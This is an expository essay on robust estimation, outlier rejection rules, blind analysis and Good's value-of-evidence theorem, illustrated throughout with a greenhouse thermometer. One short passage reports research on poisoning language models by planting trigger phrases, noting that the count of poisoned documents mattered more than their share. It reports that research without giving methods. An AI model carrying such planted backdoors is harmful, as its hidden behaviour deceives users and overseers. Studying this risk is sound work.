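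The agent has to set the cap in proportion to the normal scatter of the readings, and if it doesn't know the scatter, it must estimate it from the same suspect data. The usual robust estimate is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between the readings and their median. In the greenhouse those distances are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 15.2, so the median absolute deviation is 0.2 °C. Multiplying it by 1.48, which makes it match the standard deviation for normal data, gives 0.30 °C. This measure can also break down by shrinking to zero. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values in which 1.3 occurs five times. Changing a single value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, and the median absolute deviation drops to zero. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees would routinely produce ties like these, and when the estimated scatter is zero, any reading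 that differs from the median is infinitely far from it in units of scatter.

A cap can also do harm when the genuine readings include rare, very large values. Average rainfall, for example, depends heavily on a few storms, so an agent that caps its readings will underestimate it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse the trade-off between this error and the error from corrupted readings. Suppose the probability of a genuine value above u falls off like 1/u^q. A cap at τ then lowers the average by about 1/τ^(q−1), while a fraction ε of corrupted readings can raise it by up to about ετ. A higher cap reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when τ is about ε^(−1/q), and the error is then about ε^(1−1/q). If q = 2 and 1 per cent of readings are bad, the best cap is around 10 and the error around 0.1, in units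 of the distribution's scale. For q = 2 the error grows as √ε, the same rate as when an agent knows only that the variance of its clean readings is bounded.

### Damage short of breakdown

An estimate can be useless long before it breaks down, and a seriously damaged estimate may never meet the definition of breakdown. The greenhouse thermometer's scale ends at 125 °C, so one false reading in five can raise the mean by at most 21 degrees. On a strict reading of the definition, the mean never breaks down.

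Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical measure "very pessimistic" because it considers only the worst case of unlimited error. They ask how many readings an adversary would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, and how far a given number of changes could move it. For the five clean greenhouse readings, one change can move the median by 0.1 °C and two can move it by 0.3 °C. They also ask how many observations would have to be different to change the result of a statistical test. An agent often needs to know the same thing about its own decisions. If the controller opens the vents when its estimate passes 25 °C, one false reading can open them when the estimate is a mean, but it takes three when the estimate is a median.

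For large samples, the corresponding measure is the largest bias that a given contamination rate can cause. For the median under Huber's model, it equals the unavoidable error from the earlier two-worlds argument, and a short calculation shows why. Let the clean readings follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the adversary put all its readings on the high side. The median b is the value with half of all readings below it, and only clean readings lie there, so

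(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

At ε = 0.2 this is 0.32 standard deviations (0.10 °C in the greenhouse), between the earlier figures of 0.14 for ε = 0.1 and 0.97 for ε = 0.4. Huber's estimator with its usual cap is more precise on clean data but protects slightly less against bad data, with a worst bias of about 0.18 at ε = 0.1.

The adversary can do all this without extreme values. At ε = 0.1, false readings of 20.1 °C bias the median as much as false readings of 85 °C, because both lie above it. In small samples, ordinary noise matters more than this bias. The median of five readings has a standard error of about 0.17 °C, four times the worst bias of 0.04 °C at this corruption rate. The standard error falls to the level of the bias at about 80 readings, after which collecting more does little good.

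Whether the corrupted share is the quantity that matters, as all these measures assume, depends on which output is measured. When Souly and colleagues planted trigger phrases in language models, the number of bad documents mattered, not their share. Anthropic, which did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits this finding to simple triggers for low-stakes behaviour. Halder and colleagues instead measured the overall quality of a model's predictions on clean text, and found that the damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted fraction.

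### Many measurements at once

The median handles corruption about as well as any estimate can when each observation is a single number, but it does much worse when each observation is a long list of numbers.

Suppose a large greenhouse has 400 thermometers, and the controller records a snapshot of all their readings once a minute. The air is still, and the thermometers have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. An adversary corrupts one snapshot in ten, replacing each thermometer's reading with a false one that is either 0.3 °C too high or 0.3 °C too low. It chooses a direction for each thermometer and uses the same directions in every corrupted snapshot.

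No test of a single thermometer will reveal this, because every false reading is an ordinary one standard deviation from the truth, and each thermometer's variance over all the snapshots is 0.99 of its normal value. The total size of the error in a snapshot doesn't help either. In a clean snapshot, 400 independent errors of typical size 1 combine, by Pythagoras's theorem, to a distance of about √400 = 20 standard deviations from the true temperatures, and the corrupted snapshots are also 20 away.

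But the false readings all shift the estimate in the same direction. The average for each thermometer is off by 0.1 standard deviations, and over 400 thermometers these errors combine to 0.1 × 20 = 2 standard deviations. The median taken separately for each thermometer does worse, because each one is off by 0.14, its largest possible bias at ε = 0.1, and these errors combine to 2.8. Errors of 0.03 or 0.04 °C are harmless on any one thermometer, but together they could mislead an agent looking for a faint pattern of warm and cool spots across the house.

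The error of both methods can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) reviews the natural alternatives. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the observations, can also grow with √d. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the ordinary median, is provably robust, but the running time of the best known algorithms for it grows exponentially with d.

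The breakdown point can also fall if an agent needs an estimator that moves with the data under any shift, rotation or stretching. The coordinate-by-coordinate median keeps its breakdown point of one half, but it fails this requirement because its answer depends on the choice of axes. Davies and Gather consider three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, an estimator that meets the requirement has to return the centre. If an adversary drags one corner away, the result is a stretched version of the same triangle, so the estimate has to move to the new centre, however far away that is. One bad point in three is therefore enough to break the estimator, and in k dimensions there are samples for which one in k + 1 is enough.

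### The filter algorithm

Diakonikolas and colleagues found a fast algorithm that avoids the √d problem. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published a related method at about the same time. Diakonikolas and colleagues' method relies on the fact that an adversary who corrupts only a few observations can move the average a long way only by placing them far out in a shared direction, which inflates the variance in that direction.

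In the greenhouse, the direction is the adversary's pattern of highs and lows. Each snapshot's score is the sum of its 400 errors, with the sign flipped for thermometers the adversary pushes down, divided by 20. Clean snapshots have scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every corrupted snapshot has a score of 20. The variance of the scores over all the snapshots is about 37, compared with 1 for clean data.

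The controller isn't given the pattern but can find it by looking for the direction in which the variance is most abnormal. The algorithm below assumes that the observations' normal scatter is known and that they have been rescaled so that the variance should be 1 in every direction.

1. Discard any observations that are wildly far from the rest.
2. Compute the average of the remaining observations and their covariance matrix, a table from which one can read off the variance in any direction.
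3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. This is a standard eigenvector calculation.
4. If the difference is no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the average.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each observation lies from the average along that direction. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times as many observations as a normal curve would allow, and remove all of those.
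6. Go back to step 2.

The average score along the greenhouse pattern is 2, so the corrupted snapshots lie 18 from that average and nearly all the clean ones lie within 6 of it. A cut-off of 10 removes the corrupted snapshots in one round and keeps the clean ones. If a cleverer adversary spread its observations over several directions and distances, the algorithm would need more rounds and might also discard some clean observations. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that each round removes more corrupted observations than clean ones, so the process must eventually stop.

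Stopping at step 4 is safe because a small excess variance limits how far corrupted observations can shift the average. If a fraction ε of the observations shifts the average by Δ, they must lie about Δ/ε from the rest on average, and they add about ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the excess variance is at most of the order of ε log(1/ε), then Δ is at most of the order of ε√log(1/ε). That is the algorithm's error bound, and it doesn't depend on d. Any corrupted observations that remain after filtering are too close to the rest to shift the average much, so the algorithm doesn't need to find them.

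The number of observations it needs does depend on d, and is on the order of d/ε² times some logarithmic factors. For 400 thermometers and ε = 0.1, this comes to at least 40,000 snapshots, or four weeks of data at one a minute. The bound also applies only when ε is small enough. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that earlier efficient methods that tolerate corruption up to one half did not achieve the best possible error close to that limit.

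A more serious limitation is that the agent has to know what normal variation looks like. If the sun comes out for one minute in ten and warms the whole greenhouse, the readings of all 400 thermometers rise together. This raises the variance along that direction just as an attack would, so the filter would delete the sunny minutes. Diakonikolas and colleagues have a version for observations whose usual scatter is unknown, which needs a number of observations proportional to d² instead of d. But it still assumes that the clean observations follow a single normal distribution, which isn't true of readings from a greenhouse with occasional sunshine.

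### When most of the readings are bad

The one-half limit is for the worst case, in which the corrupted readings form a perfect copy of the sound ones, shifted to different values. Real corruption is usually messier. Davies and Gather point out that if a small part of the data lies very close to a straight line, an agent may be able to find that line even when 99 per cent of the data is noise.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that an agent can learn even when only a minority of its data is sound, if it accepts a weaker goal than a single accurate estimate. The agent produces a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable estimation.

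Suppose ten thermometers hang in the same greenhouse. Three read close to 20 °C, three close to 26 °C, three close to 35 °C, and the last reads 12 °C. The agent assumes only that at least 30 per cent of them are accurate. Any of the three clusters could then be the accurate one, but the 12 °C reading could not be accurate, because at least two others would have to be near it. So the agent's list of candidate temperatures is 20, 26 and 35 °C.

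The same reasoning works for any fraction α of sound data. False readings close to the sound ones shift the average only a little, while those further away form clusters of their own. A credible cluster must contain about a fraction α of the data, so there can be only about 1/α of them. If the sound data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' algorithm returns a list of candidate means whose length is at most a constant times 1/α, with at least one candidate within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. When α is 0.1, that expression is about 5.5σ, so the guarantee is much looser than those available when most of the data are sound. It holds in any number of dimensions d, provided the agent has at least d/α observations.

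Choosing from the list requires information from outside the data. Charikar and colleagues consider an agent that also has a few verified observations, known to come from the process it wants to learn about. They had in mind cases such as large crowdsourced datasets, where one can afford to check only a handful of entries. The number of verified observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a long list requires few. In the greenhouse, one is enough. The keeper walks in with a thermometer she has just tested in melting ice and reads 26.1 °C, so the agent can drop 20 and 35. If she had used an untested thermometer from the same faulty batch as the three that read 35, it would probably have read 35 too, and the agent would have chosen the wrong candidate with more confidence than before.

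## Rejection rules and what they cost

The median and Huber's estimator limit the effect of a bad reading without anyone having to identify it. An older practice is to throw out the readings that look wrong and average the rest. People who do this by eye can easily throw out readings that conflict with the answer they want, so many scientists have preferred a rejection rule, which sets the criteria for leaving out readings in advance.

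### From Bessel to Wright

According to Anscombe, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because of its large residual. He gave every completed observation equal weight because he believed only this would "remove arbitrariness from our results". On the greenhouse data, his policy gives 23.0 °C.

In 1852 Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection criterion based on probability. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, Peirce's criterion compares the likelihood of the full set of residuals with the likelihood when some readings are treated as abnormal. William Chauvenet offered a simpler rule in 1863. With n readings, he rejected any whose deviation had a probability below 1/(2n) under the normal curve. The cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations for five readings and 3.48 for a thousand.

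In 1884 Wright proposed that a "computer" (then a person who did calculations) who had not made the observations should reject any reading more than 3.37 standard deviations from the mean. If the errors followed the normal curve, this would remove only about one sound reading in a thousand, "and therefore little damage will be done in any case". Most statisticians of Anscombe's day instead chose cut-offs that would reject at least one reading in about 5 per cent of clean datasets.

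Anscombe gave rough figures for how many sound readings each rule removes. The last two columns apply these figures to the greenhouse thermometer's 1,440 readings a day.

| Rule | Sound readings rejected | Per day, in batches of 5 | Per day, as one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, Chauvenet | 1 in 2n | 144 | 0.5 |
| 5 per cent rules | 1 in 20n | 14 | 0.05 |
| Wright | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

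Under every rule except Wright's, the number of good readings the controller loses depends on how it divides up the day, which is unrelated to how often the thermometer fails. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained, or seemed to have asked, why rejection rates should work this way.

### Premium and protection

Anscombe thought his predecessors had mistaken rejection rules for significance tests. A significance test suits someone who wants to find out whether spurious readings occur, but a chemist who runs the same analysis every day may already be sure they do and want protection from them. Anscombe therefore compared rejection rules to fire insurance. A householder choosing a policy should ask what the premium is, how much protection it gives, and how great the danger of fire is.

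Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when every reading is sound. The protection is the reduction in mean squared error when some readings are spurious.

The greenhouse controller has five readings and knows that their normal standard deviation is 0.3 °C. For a sample like this, Anscombe's tables give a cut-off of 2.87 standard deviations for a premium of 2 per cent, or 3.08 for 1 per cent. The controller finds the reading furthest from the mean of all five. With the 2 per cent premium, if that reading is more than 0.86 °C from the mean, the controller drops it and averages the other four. When all the readings are sound, it will drop about 1.3 readings in every thousand.

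The rule allows only one rejection at a time because a false reading can pull the mean away from all the others. Here, the false reading of 35.2 °C raises the mean to 23.0 °C, so even the closest of the five readings, 20.2 °C, is 2.8 °C away. A controller that rejected every reading more than 0.86 °C from the mean would have no readings left. If it drops only the 35.2 °C reading, the new mean is 19.95 °C, and on a second pass the remaining readings are all within 0.25 °C of it.

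Without a rejection rule, one reading that is wrong by b standard deviations multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + b²/n. Anscombe also derived an approximate formula for the error with the rule. The table uses both formulas to show the typical error in degrees for the greenhouse, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Fault in one of the five readings | Typical error without the rule | Typical error with the rule |
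|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 °C | 0.136 °C |
| 0.6 °C | 0.18 °C | 0.18 °C |
| 1.1 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.21 °C |
| 1.7 °C | 0.37 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 15.2 °C | 3.0 °C | 0.15 °C |

The rule gives no protection against a fault of 0.6 °C, but a fault that small does little harm. It misses a fault of 1.1 °C about half the time, so the typical error is larger than for a much worse fault. For faults of 1.7 °C or more, the controller does almost as well as it would if the faulty reading were always left out.

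An agent doesn't need to know the exact fault rate to decide whether to use the rule, just as a householder doesn't need to know the exact risk of fire to buy a cheap policy. The 2 per cent premium is worthwhile if more than about one batch in 320 contains a fault of 1.7 °C, or one in 25,000 a fault of 15 °C. Anscombe pointed out that people already accept a similar loss when they round their data to the nearest half standard deviation.

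A rejection rule gives weaker protection when an experimenter estimates many unknowns from the same readings. For a single average of a large sample, a premium of 2 per cent gives good protection against errors of 5.1 standard deviations or more. In an experiment that estimates four unknowns for every five readings, the figure is 12.8. A bad reading can pull the fitted values towards itself, which leaves a smaller residual and spoils more of the estimates.

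In *Outlier Impact*, Ting, Gorbachev and Shen (2026) also judge outliers by their consequences. They work at Meta on experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. Suppose one of a million roughly normal data points lies 10 standard deviations from the mean. This is extremely improbable, but the point moves the mean by only a hundredth of its standard error and raises the false-positive rate, the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, from 5 per cent to 5.1. Ting and colleagues would leave it in, because their method flags extreme values only if they raise the false-positive rate by more than the experimenter will tolerate. To calculate the increase, the method replaces the most extreme values with those a normal curve would predict.

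### Masking

The greenhouse calculation used a standard deviation known beforehand. If an agent has to estimate it from the suspect readings, outliers can distort the average and the spread enough to go undetected, a problem called masking.

The standard deviation of the five greenhouse readings is 6.8 °C, nearly all of it due to the false one. That reading, 35.2 °C, is 12.2 °C above the mean, which is 12.2 ÷ 6.8 = 1.79 standard deviations. A rule that rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore keeps it, as does a rule with a cut-off of two.

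A worse fault would not help. If the reading had been 5,000 °C, its score would still have been 1.79, because there is a ceiling. Let d be the distance from the mean to the most extreme reading. The deviations of all n readings add up to zero, so the other n − 1 must add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). The sample variance s² is the sum of all the squares divided by n − 1, which gives

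s² ≥ [d² + d²/(n − 1)] ÷ (n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1)², and therefore d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

In a sample of five readings, no reading can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the sample mean. In a sample of ten, the limit is 2.85. A three-sigma rule based on these statistics can therefore never reject a reading in a sample of ten or fewer, however extreme it is.

Anscombe applied this to sets of three readings, which are common in chemical analysis. The ceiling is 1.1547, and a premium of 2 per cent requires a cut-off of 1.1546. At that cut-off, a reading would have to be wrong by 79 standard deviations, or 24 °C in the greenhouse, to have an even chance of rejection. He called the rule "utterly useless and absurd", and guessed that any rule using an estimated standard deviation would perform poorly with less than about 30 readings' worth of information about the scatter.

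Several bad readings can also keep one another from being rejected. Suppose the controller has 20 readings, 19 close to 20 °C and one at 35 °C. The reading at 35 °C is about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma rule rejects it. If two of the 20 are at 35 °C, each is only about 2.9 standard deviations away and both stay. In a sample of any size, once a tenth of the readings share a false value, a three-sigma rule will not reject any of them, no matter how far off that value is. Peirce's criterion is less vulnerable because it tests several suspect readings together.

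The more reliable solution is to measure the distances with statistics that a few bad readings can't move far. The Hampel rule, named after Frank Hampel, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

score = |reading − median| ÷ (1.48 × MAD)

The 35.2 reading is 15.2 °C above the greenhouse median, so it scores 15.2 ÷ 0.30, or about 51. No other reading scores above about 1. If the 20.2 reading had also been recorded as 35.2, each false reading would score 34. The rule works until half the readings are bad, as expected from the breakdown points of the median and the MAD.

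The Hampel rule can reject good readings in small samples, because a MAD calculated from five readings is often much too small. Take the readings 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.5. All five are plausible for a working thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, but the MAD is only 0.1 °C, so the last reading scores 3.4 and the rule rejects it. Using the known standard deviation gives it a score of 1.7. An agent that has a good record of its sensor's normal scatter should use that record, and use the MAD only when it has none. The rule is also slow to accept real change. If the controller applies it to the latest five readings and the heater jams on, the rule will reject the first two readings at 35 °C and accept the third, because most of the five readings will then be at the new temperature.

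### Why a rule must not look at the hypothesis

Suppose a grower wants to know whether a new vent changes the temperature. She takes 20 readings in a house with the vent and 20 in a house without it. The vent makes no difference. Both houses are at 20 °C, but an occasional gust from the heater produces a true reading of 35 °C. By chance, the readings from the first house include two gusts and those from the second include one, so the averages are 21.5 and 20.75 °C.

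The grower then applies a three-sigma rule to each house separately. The single gust in the second house is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule removes it. The two gusts in the first house mask each other, so both stay. This doubles the difference between the houses, from 0.75 to 1.5 °C. If she had pooled all 40 readings, each gust would have been about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. The rule would have removed all three, and the difference would have disappeared.

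André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that papers in a leading psychology journal commonly excluded outliers either across all the data or separately within each condition. In simulated experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, he showed that excluding them within each condition could produce false-positive rates as high as 43 per cent, where researchers usually aim for 5. The rate was inflated across many tests, cut-offs and sample sizes. This happens because a significance test calculates how surprising the data would be if the conditions did not differ, but a researcher who sets a separate cut-off for each condition has already treated them as different. André concluded that any exclusion procedure that isn't blind to the hypothesis may inflate the false-positive rate.

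The false positive rate is especially high when researchers can adjust the cut-off after seeing how it affects the result, as Bakker and Wicherts found in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error* (2014). *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion Without Overestimating the Evidence* shows that exclusion can also inflate the Bayes factor, which compares how probable two hypotheses make the data. The remedy in its title is to truncate the likelihood to match the exclusion, since readings that survive a cut-off no longer follow a full normal curve.

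Removing outliers from the pooled data can also distort the results. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, simulated experiments in which the two groups truly differed. In one, the data were normal, the true means were 0.8 standard deviations apart, and the pooled rule removed everything beyond two standard deviations. This mostly removed low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one, so the estimated difference was 18 per cent too small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56 per cent of the time. Pooling can even create false positives if one group is more variable than the other and the data are skewed.

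Karch advises correcting or deleting readings that are identifiably wrong, and using robust methods on the rest instead of removing outliers. This seems right when nobody knows why a value is extreme. But outliers affected both groups alike in his simulations, so his results are little evidence about a fault that affects only one. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a reply to André, defends separate cut-offs in cases where a pooled one would make selection bias worse. The grower therefore needs a model of the contamination to choose between the procedures, and she has to choose before she sees which procedure favours her vent.

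*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing and engineering researchers, advises them to write down the grounds for excluding a run before the experiment starts and to base them on events such as a crash or a lost connection, never on the result itself. They should report how many runs they excluded and, if it matters, give the result with and without them. The guide also warns that a failed run may be a finding. If a method crashes 5 per cent of the time, leaving out the crashes makes it look better than it is.

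### Blind analysis

Physicists have gone further and hidden the answer from themselves. Frank Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1932, depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and learned the true value only after finishing the rest of the analysis. He warned how easily an experimenter can "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

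Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, show how a small bias in rejection rules can create a false signal. Physicists select events through a series of cuts, each of which is a rejection rule. Suppose an analysis starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten cuts that should each keep 90 per cent. About 870 events should remain, give or take 30. If the physicists tune each cut while watching the result, and each keeps 1 per cent more events than it should, the final count grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. The roughly 90 extra events are three times the normal scatter and look like a new particle. Klein and Roodman add that a consistent bias of 1 per cent is not easy to achieve in practice.

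The historical evidence for such bias is suggestive but inconclusive. Klein and Roodman compared about 80 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages published before each one. The measurements were closer to those averages than to the values physicists accept today. Experimenters may have stopped looking for errors once they got the expected answer, but they may also have used techniques with the same undiscovered flaw.

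One way to blind an analysis is to hide the region of the data where a signal would appear. Physicists on Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which searched for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon, set their rules for rejecting events using data outside that region. When they looked inside it, they found no events. Another way is to add a secret number to the result. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes adding a secret offset to a microwave frequency and leaving the encrypted value with someone outside the collaboration. After the physicists finished the analysis, they learned that the offset was −1,926 Hz.

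A hidden offset works well with a rejection rule. If a colleague adds the same secret number to all the grower's temperature readings, the distances between them don't change, so the Hampel rule rejects the same readings as before. The grower can't see whether the rejections bring the average closer to the temperature she expected, but she can still see whether they raise or lower it. The KTeV collaboration, which studied a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, hid the direction of such changes by also concealing whether its result had been multiplied by −1.

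Blinding can make it legitimate to drop data that nobody can explain. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, measured how matter clumps together in the universe, using galaxies sorted into bins by distance. While the results were still hidden, several consistency tests failed and one bin behaved strangely. The team reviewed most of the analysis without finding the cause, then dropped all data involving that bin, following a process set in advance. Readers would have had good reason to be suspicious if the team had already seen the results. The tests then passed, and after revealing the results, the team found that leaving out the bin had made no meaningful difference.

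An anomaly can also be repairable. KATRIN, an experiment in Germany, was looking for the sterile neutrino, a hypothetical particle. One of its measurement campaigns showed an apparent signal at 99.98 per cent confidence, while the others showed none. *Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2025) reports that the team suspended the unblinding and investigated. They found that they had combined data from periods with different settings, which can't simply be added together. They corrected the procedure and kept the data. A rule that rejected the odd campaign would have thrown away good measurements and left the mistake in place.

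Blinding can also make faults harder to find. *Status of the $S_8$ Tension* (2026), a review of cosmological measurements, cites a sky survey whose team found that blinding had "effectively hampered the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects". Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible. They also think researchers who find an error after unblinding may correct it rather than publish a mistaken answer, provided they disclose the correction.

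### Rules and individual judgement

None of the blind techniques that Klein and Roodman describe can be used when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time. Some experimenters would consider giving up such inspection a serious loss, because judging each case separately uses more information. An observer may know that someone bumped the table or that a clerk often misreads sevens, while a rejection rule usually depends only on a reading's size.

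Anscombe gave a good example. An experimenter tests three treatments on nine plots, arranged so that each treatment occurs once in every row and column. One plot yields 13.9, and the others yield between 4.9 and 6.4. After the experimenter estimates the effects of rows, columns and treatments, three plots have the same large residual: the 13.9, a 6.4 and a 6.3. A rule based on residuals can't distinguish between them, and rejecting all three would leave too few plots for the analysis. But rejecting the 6.4 or the 6.3 would imply a negative yield for that plot and implausibly large effects. The experimenter may well guess that someone wrote 13.9 instead of 3.9.

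Anscombe wanted to know what happens when people apply a rule routinely and without thinking. He did not claim that a rule should always replace this kind of judgement, and he hoped the answer would also help those who judge outliers "on their merits". He argued that someone with a great many readings may prefer a procedure whose long-run effect is known. The premium and the protection are hard to calculate for a person's judgement, which may vary from day to day. This argument is strong when a controller receives 1,440 readings a day, but much weaker when an experimenter has nine plots and time to think about each.

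Judgement also allows the bias that Dunnington feared. If two readings disagree, an observer will tend to keep the one that seems reasonable, which moves the estimate towards what she already believed. Robert Millikan risked this bias when he chose which oil drops to use in measuring the electron's charge. In the nine-plot experiment, the experimenter could have written down before the harvest that yields can't be negative and that people sometimes add a digit, and a rule could have used both facts. It is harder to justify rejecting a reading because she believes the treatment effects are small, since the experiment was supposed to measure them.

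## Why an ideal Bayesian never throws data away

A rejection rule and an experienced observer both leave some readings out of the estimate, but an ideal Bayesian agent uses every reading it has received. It holds a probability for every hypothesis and revises them all by Bayes' theorem whenever a reading arrives. It uses even the 35.2 °C reading, and can still conclude that the greenhouse is at about 20 °C. The argument for using every reading rests on a principle about evidence and a proof that an agent can't expect to lose by doing so.

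### Using all the evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the principle in 1950 and called it the requirement of total evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, Carnap treated the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence as a matter of logic. This probability gives a person's fair betting odds only if it is conditioned on all the relevant evidence that person has.

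In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) describes the puzzle that the requirement solves. Suppose people aged 50 to 60 are more likely to live another fifteen years than people aged 55 to 65. Jones belongs to both groups, so two apparently sound arguments give different probabilities for his survival. Carnap's answer is that each argument leaves out one of the facts about Jones's age, which together put him between 55 and 60. An agent that deletes readings can create the same conflict. It can infer from four of the greenhouse readings that the air is near 20 °C, and from the fifth alone that it is near 35 °C.

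Suppes distrusted the requirement to use all available evidence. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and statisticians often estimate from part of their data because using all of it would be unwieldy. This objection is mostly about effort, and it gives an agent that already has five readings no reason to ignore one. Suppes also found it suspicious that deductive logic needs no such rule. That objection seems weak, because a new premise can never invalidate a valid proof, while new evidence can easily lower a probability.

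In 1957, A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a 1967 note. He showed that if an observation is free, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by observing before it chooses. Expected utility is the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history, which includes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a closely related argument that Hosiasson published in 1931.

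Suppose a warning light has raised the probability of a jammed heater to 10 per cent. If the heater has jammed and the vents stay shut, the damage to the crop has a utility of −100. If the heater is fine and the controller opens the vents, the chill has a utility of −20. The other two outcomes have a utility of 0. The thermometer has a 95 per cent probability of reading high if the heater has jammed, and a 2 per cent probability of reading high because of faults if it hasn't.

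| Act | Thermometer reads high | Thermometer reads normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | −0.36 | −17.64 | −18 |
| Keep them shut | −9.5 | −0.5 | −10 |

Each cell shows how much one reading contributes to the expected utility of one act. For example, opening the vents after a false high reading contributes 0.9 × 0.02 × (−20) = −0.36. A controller that ignores the thermometer has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals −10. A controller that reads it can choose the better cell in each column, for a total of −0.36 − 0.5 = −0.86. Although the thermometer is sometimes wrong, consulting it removes more than nine tenths of the expected loss.

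The general proof compares the same two quantities. Let P(Hᵢ) be the prior of hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the likelihood of reading k, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. The cell for act j and reading k is

f(j, k) = sum over i of P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

After reading k, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under its posterior. This is the act with the highest cell in column k, because the posterior probabilities are the products P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), all divided by the same number. Good therefore had to show that

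sum over k of [highest f(j, k) in column k] ≥ highest row total

In every column, the highest cell is at least as high as the cell for the act with the highest row total. Adding up the columns gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one act is best in every column, in which case the reading could not have changed the decision. For example, consulting a thermometer that read high half the time whatever the temperature would neither help nor harm the decision.

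Good's theorem is about making new observations, whereas Carnap's requirement is about evidence the agent already has. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. A controller that deletes the 35.2 from its log before calculating has turned down a free observation. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, also uses Good's proof to justify the requirement. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that act repeatedly and choose which past observations to consult, showing that adding observations to the set they consult never lowers the expected value.

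### The conditions on the theorem

The observation has to be free. Neth remarks in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. In the vent example, the reading is worth about 9.1 units of utility, so the controller should give up anything less than that to get it. Once a reading is in memory, using it usually takes very few resources.

The agent also calculates the benefit from its own likelihoods, which may be wrong. The controller believes the thermometer gives a false high reading 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate were above 53 per cent, the controller would open the vents needlessly so often that it would do better never to look, yet it would still expect the thermometer to help. Good's theorem therefore guarantees only that an agent won't expect to lose by looking, and the agent can still lose if its model of the channel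 is wrong.

Neth's main objection is that the argument requires the agent to be certain it will update correctly. He imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If she sees the first flip land heads, she should think the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and take a modest bet with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But she suspects that she might overreact, become 90 per cent confident of heads and take a reckless bet with an expected loss of two dollars. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she should refuse to see the first flip, even though it is free and relevant. Neth gives blind grading as a real-life example, and the physicists who hide their results from themselves seem to be acting on the same reasoning. He adds that any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction in this way,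 so none should be certain it will update correctly.

Learning must also not change what the acts are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. Similarly, a greenhouse keeper who opens the door to read a thermometer lets in cold air.

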